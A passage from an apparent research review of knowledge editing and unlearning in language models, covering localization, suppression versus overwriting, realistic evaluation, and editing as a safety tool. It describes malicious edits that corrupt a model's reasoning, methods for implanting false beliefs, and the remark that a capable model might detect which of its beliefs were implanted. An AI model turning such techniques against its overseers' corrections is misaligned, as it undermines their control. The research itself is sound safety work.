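Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they attribute this to the kind of components it locates, not to localization itself. Causal tracing identifies components by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this favors components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, and that after an edit there, the model may still be able to retrieve the fact another way. They looked instead for the MLP layers that first add the fact to the model's representation of the subject, which they call the fact-lookup mechanism.

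For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on successive layers and selected the layers where the sport quickly became readable. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this, so they worked backwards from the answer, first identifying the components that affect it directly and then the MLPs that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected layers of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared this with fine-tuning layers chosen by causal tracing, fine-tuning layers chosen at random, and fine-tuning without restricting the layers.

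The difference was clearest when Guo and colleagues changed the sports of 16 or 64 individual athletes. On multiple-choice questions, a format the edits had not used, edits at the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than any alternative. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at layers chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers.

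This is good evidence that the choice of components affects how thoroughly an edit works, and it does not conflict with the 2023 result. Guo and colleagues found layers that perform a function for a whole set of facts. They did not show that the separate location of each fact predicts whether its edit succeeds. The retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks, since the CounterFact edits resisted relearning wherever they were made. They checked side effects with ordinary neighborhood prompts, without the edited statement in front, so these edits might still have the problem that CounterFact+ exposed.

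In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) later tested the general idea with knowledge whose location they knew in advance. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people. They split the people into six groups and allowed each group's data to change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget some of the groups. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the answers but were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers gave a simple gradient-based method the true locations, it erased the details well and resisted those attacks.

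Accurate localization can help a great deal, at least when there is a separate location to find. LACUNA guarantees one by placing the details to forget and the details to keep in different weights, but ordinary training does not. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) shows that, with the data and the algorithm held fixed, models that kept different knowledge more separate could forget some of it with less damage to the rest.

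Other work on unlearning gives the lookup idea partial support. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that training components chosen by localization had no general advantage over training randomly chosen ones, but suggests that factual knowledge may be an exception because the relevant MLP circuits move less during training. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) used causal tracing and tests on the weights to identify MLP layers, and reports that these layers were important for removing knowledge of particular people from models that handle images and text.

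### Whether edits overwrite the old fact

Whatever layer an editor chooses, it might replace the old fact there or merely override it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that ROME and MEMIT merely override it. For each combination of editor and model, they trained a mask that sets between 4.5% and 15.3% of the entries in an edited weight matrix to zero. They trained it to make the original answer more likely than the new one while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible. For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they trained it on 1,000 facts edited together and tested it on 1,000 different edits.

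The mask reversed 68% to 82% of the unseen ROME edits and 70% to 78% of the MEMIT edits, depending on the model. In 60% to 78% of cases, the model's top prediction also returned to what it was before the edit. Since the mask was not trained on these facts, the right answers must have come from information still in the model.

The mask shows that the old fact is recoverable, but not whether the edit had overwritten it at the chosen layer or where it was stored while the edit was active. ROME adds a term to the old matrix W. If the added terms for different facts are largest in many of the same entries, a shared mask can remove much of each term, mostly restoring W. The old answer would then return even if the edited layer had completely stopped contributing to it. The old answer could also return if other layers had stored the fact all along, since ROME doesn't change them.

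Holmov and colleagues have more direct evidence for suppression. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times larger than normal, and later attention layers amplified it. Later MLPs behaved broadly as they had for the original fact. The mask removed the surge in attention and left those MLPs largely unchanged. These results fit the attention drift that Wang, Tang and colleagues found in 2025.

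When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for edits to succeed, but more than a third of the edits still worked. Many edits had also succeeded in the 2025 experiments that prevented ROME's optimizer from working through attention. Suppression through attention is probably common, but edits can also work in other ways.

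Old facts can also resurface without any change to the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that edited models that pass the standard tests often return to the original answer when the prompt contains certain context. The paper traced this partly to attention heads in later layers that still carry the original fact. However, the added context mentions the old answer, so the model might partly be repeating a recent word. The same confound affects CounterFact+.

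The probes that Guo and colleagues used avoid that problem because they read the model's internal states directly. After fine-tuning at layers chosen by causal tracing, the probes could still identify an athlete's original sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After fine-tuning at the lookup layers, the probes detected the original sport much less often and the new one earlier and more consistently. Some of this difference is expected, since Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers. But together with the retraining results, the probe results suggest that suppression is a weakness of particular edits, not a limit on editing in general.

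## How edited models hold up in realistic use and as a safety tool

Most of the tests described so far make one edit and then have the model complete a short prompt. In practice, developers would make many edits, let the model write its own answers, and expect it to keep its other abilities. Surveys of the field found problems with this kind of use early on.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, compared ten methods. After a single edit with ROME, GPT-J gave the new answer more than 99% of the time on both zsRE and CounterFact. But it answered only about half of the questions that required one further step of reasoning from the new fact. When they made successive edits to the same model, ROME still worked well after 10 edits but had deteriorated by 100. ROME also mostly failed on OPT-13B, because it has to invert a matrix that has no inverse in that model.

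*Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) concluded that edited models struggle to draw inferences from new facts, change facts they should keep, and lose general ability, particularly if the method alters the model's weights. It cited CounterFact+ on side effects and recommended more work on keeping new facts outside the model, in a database or a collection of documents. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) still found problems with inferences, with ROME usually doing worse on the logical consequences of an edit than on the edit itself. However, it tested GPT-2 models, which scored poorly on both.

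### Letting the model write its own answer

The near-perfect scores for single edits depend partly on how researchers grade the answers. One question in the QAEdit benchmark asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the edit is supposed to make the model answer "Horacio Coppola". Under the usual method, called teacher forcing, the tester checks whether the model's first word is "Horacio". Whatever the model predicted, the tester then supplies the correct "Horacio" and checks the next word. A model that would have started with "Pablo" can still get "Coppola" right and earn half the marks. The tester also ignores anything after the second word. (In reality the procedure works on tokens, but the principle is the same.)

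In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models continue from their own words and decide when to stop, because real users can't supply the right answer as the model writes. Another language model judged the results. The team built QAEdit from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited in the answers to questions that each model had got wrong. On QAEdit with Llama-2-7B, ROME's reliability, meaning its success on the edited question itself, was 0.955 under the usual scoring and 0.585 under the realistic one. On CounterFact it fell less, from 0.996 to 0.836.

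The realistic test changes four things at once, so Yang and colleagues also varied them separately. The table shows their results for ROME on Llama 3 8B, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring method | ROME's reliability |
|---|---|
| Usual method | 0.985 |
| Put task instructions before the question | 0.930 |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 0.851 |
| Judge the whole answer instead of counting matching tokens | 0.783 |
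| Let the model decide when to stop | 0.556 |

The last change lowered performance more than the other three combined. Edited models often gave the right answer, then repeated it or added something false. One gave the target answer, "Mary Kom", to a question about India's parliament, then continued with a remark about Olympic boxing. Part of the drop therefore came from models that learned the new fact but could not stop after stating it. A user would still get a bad answer, though this fault may be easier to fix than a failure to learn the fact.

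The usual scoring also hid large differences between methods. On Llama-2-7B, it gave the side-memory method WISE 0.998 and a simple form of fine-tuning 1.000. Under realistic scoring, WISE fell to 0.216 and fine-tuning to 0.611, slightly above ROME.

### Many edits in a row

When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average reliability under realistic scoring fell to about 10%, and ROME's fell to 0.1%. Editing one fact at a time puts MEMIT at a disadvantage, since it did best when it received all the edits in one batch. But no method they tested in batches exceeded 30% at 1,000 edits.

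AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method from 2025, tries to prevent this kind of accumulated damage. It multiplies the proposed change Δ by a matrix P that removes the directions occupied by keys from ordinary text. If K₀ holds those keys, then PK₀ ≈ 0, and so

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

The layer responds to the old keys almost as it did before the edit. Other facts about the edited subject are less protected, because they use nearly the same key as the edit.

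*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared AlphaEdit with ten other methods on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It tested 1, 10 and 100 edits, then whole datasets of edits, again letting the models answer freely. ROME and most other methods that change weights fell close to zero on every measure. AlphaEdit did much better, scoring 69.5% on the edited questions and 55.5% on rewordings with Llama 3.1 8B, but it scored only 8.4% on locality (unrelated questions) and 8.6% on portability (questions that require reasoning from the new fact).

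The locality figure seems to suggest that AlphaEdit destroyed over 90% of the model's other knowledge, but the measure counts correct answers to unrelated questions, and the models get many of these wrong before any edit. Ren and colleagues report the unedited score for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and it is only 15.5%. These are that model's results on zsRE after sequential editing, in percent:

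| Method | Edited questions | Rewordings | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

AlphaEdit lost about half of the correct answers on unrelated questions, which is serious damage but far less than a score of 8 out of 100 would suggest.

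The best method in the table, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), stores new facts as text instead of changing the weights. When a question arrives, it finds the relevant facts and puts them in the prompt. It beat every weight-editing method in all the conditions that Ren and colleagues tested. Each answer takes longer, though, because the system has to search its store and the model has to read a longer prompt. SCR also leaves the old fact in the weights, so it is better suited to keeping answers current than to removing knowledge.

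Ren and colleagues found a further problem in reasoning models. In some cases, an edit produced the intended next word, but the model then reasoned its way back to the old fact or invented an explanation to reconcile it with the new one.

### Why small edits might cause wide damage

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for the collapse. They record a layer's hidden states on n inputs and split the variation into directions at right angles to one another. Each direction k has a singular value σₖ, and the typical size of the model's signal along it is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts the state by cₖ in that direction, the relative change is

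Rₖ = √n · |cₖ| / σₖ

A shift that matters little where the signal is strong can overwhelm a weak signal. In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is about 75 million times the smallest. If successive edits cause shifts in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

The argument assumes that signal strengths are very uneven, that each edit is small, and that the directions stay roughly fixed. Measurements support the first assumption well, but the third soon fails. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1, the alignment between the ten strongest directions before and after ROME edits (where 1 means a perfect match) was 0.97 after 10 edits and 0.27 after 20. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.96 after all the edits in the dataset. Ren and colleagues argue that this drift makes the damage worse than their formula predicts.

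The formula doesn't show that the weak directions matter for the model's answers, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. They infer a link because reliability fell as Rₖ rose, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. But both quantities change as edits accumulate, so anything else that worsens with the number of edits would produce a similar correlation. Their single-edit measurements also fit the account poorly. After one edit of Llama 3.1, Rₖ exceeded 1 in over 99.9% of directions at the measured layers for both ROME and AlphaEdit, but in at most 0.34% for MEND. Yet ROME and MEND collapsed under repeated editing and AlphaEdit did not. Ren and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

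### Choosing which documents to believe

Developers might combine edited weights with retrieval, which requires the model to decide whether to trust its memory or a document. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, tested whether 1,000 edits affect this decision for facts that nobody edited. Anand gave Qwen2.5-7B passages that contradicted its remembered answers. Some contained genuine updates and others were false. For each passage, the measure was

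M = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A large margin in either direction means that the model clearly favors one answer. Ideally, the model is right most often when the margin is large, so that a system can use the model's answers in those cases and withhold an answer in the rest.

The cleanest result came from gentle fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. After 1,000 edits, the model still scored 62.75% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but its margins had become a much worse guide to which answer was right. Among the quarter of decisions with the largest margins, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no such effect. The edited model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

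MEMIT worsened these decisions by a similar amount and lowered the MMLU score slightly, to 60.5%. The model became more likely to keep its own answer after LoRA, but more likely to accept the text it was given after MEMIT. In a full retrieval test, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. Every question in that test came with a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document, so accuracy would probably fall less in ordinary use.

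AlphaEdit did far worse on this model. The edits still succeeded and the ordinary neighborhood test looked normal, but the edited model's MMLU score fell to 27.5%, about what guessing would achieve. Ren and colleagues had found that AlphaEdit largely preserved a model's reasoning after 100 edits. Anand made ten times as many edits on a different model, and estimated the statistics about ordinary keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection. Ren and colleagues also report that AlphaEdit is sensitive to its settings and did not work on Llama 2 or Mistral. A developer therefore can't assume AlphaEdit will be safe on a new model, and the standard editing scores might not reveal the damage.

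### Editing as a safety tool

The hope for AI safety is that model editing could let developers correct a model's dangerous mistakes, remove knowledge that people could misuse, or otherwise control what the model believes. Attackers can use the same techniques. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin et al., 2026) reports that malicious edits can make a model's reasoning false or unsafe while largely preserving its general abilities.

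For the safety uses, it isn't enough that a model repeats the new fact when asked. It has to act on the fact and keep doing so under pressure. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call this belief depth and measure it in three ways:

- **Generality:** does the model use the fact in related tasks? If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, that should affect the code it writes for a smart oven and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
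- **Robustness:** does the belief survive when a prompt tells the model that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it over four turns?
- **Internal representations:** do probes trained to separate true from false statements classify the implanted claim as true?

Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared AlphaEdit with persuasive system prompts and with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that presuppose the false fact.

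AlphaEdit performed poorly on all three measures. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Prompting did well on generality, but models often gave up the claim when challenged.

The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it was designed to link one subject to one new object. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole narratives with background and consequences, so they had to break each one into single-sentence edits. Short sentences lost the context that connected them. Longer ones caused a different problem, because AlphaEdit takes the subject's key from its last token, where the model has already mixed in information from the earlier words. Generating more versions of each edit did not consistently help. AlphaEdit also did worse in Ren and colleagues' tests when they converted descriptions of events into sets of triples.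 These results show that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for implanting complex beliefs, but they are weaker evidence about how deeply it can change a single simple fact.

### Training on documents about a false world

Synthetic document finetuning starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposes kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and writes and revises 40,000 such documents. The target model trains on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages, without anyone choosing a layer where the fact should go.

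For most facts, the resulting beliefs carried over to related tasks and survived direct challenges. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but much worse when the model had to apply it elsewhere. Even adapters of rank one, the same rank as ROME's change, worked well after ten passes through the documents, so low rank alone probably does not explain why ROME's edits are shallow.

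The method was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Some of the success with recent events is weak evidence that the method works, since the unedited model already treated many of those claims as plausible.

Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Standard probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained new probes to tell them apart. These probes detected most of the false facts, missing only the most plausible. They may have responded to the style of the synthetic documents rather than to disbelief, but a capable model might use the same clues to work out which of its beliefs someone had implanted.

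These tests also don't show that the method can remove dangerous knowledge. Slocum and colleagues studied how firmly a model holds a new claim, but did not test whether an attacker could recover the old one. That risk is real for other methods, since old facts often resurfaced after the edits discussed earlier.

The method also has a specificity problem. Its basic form made models mention the implanted fact in answers to questions only distantly related to it. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding the ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag, so that the model learned to associate the topic with the tag. The final models still brought up the subject somewhat more than the original. This resembles the "loud facts" that led to CounterFact+, even though the training didn't target a particular location in the model.
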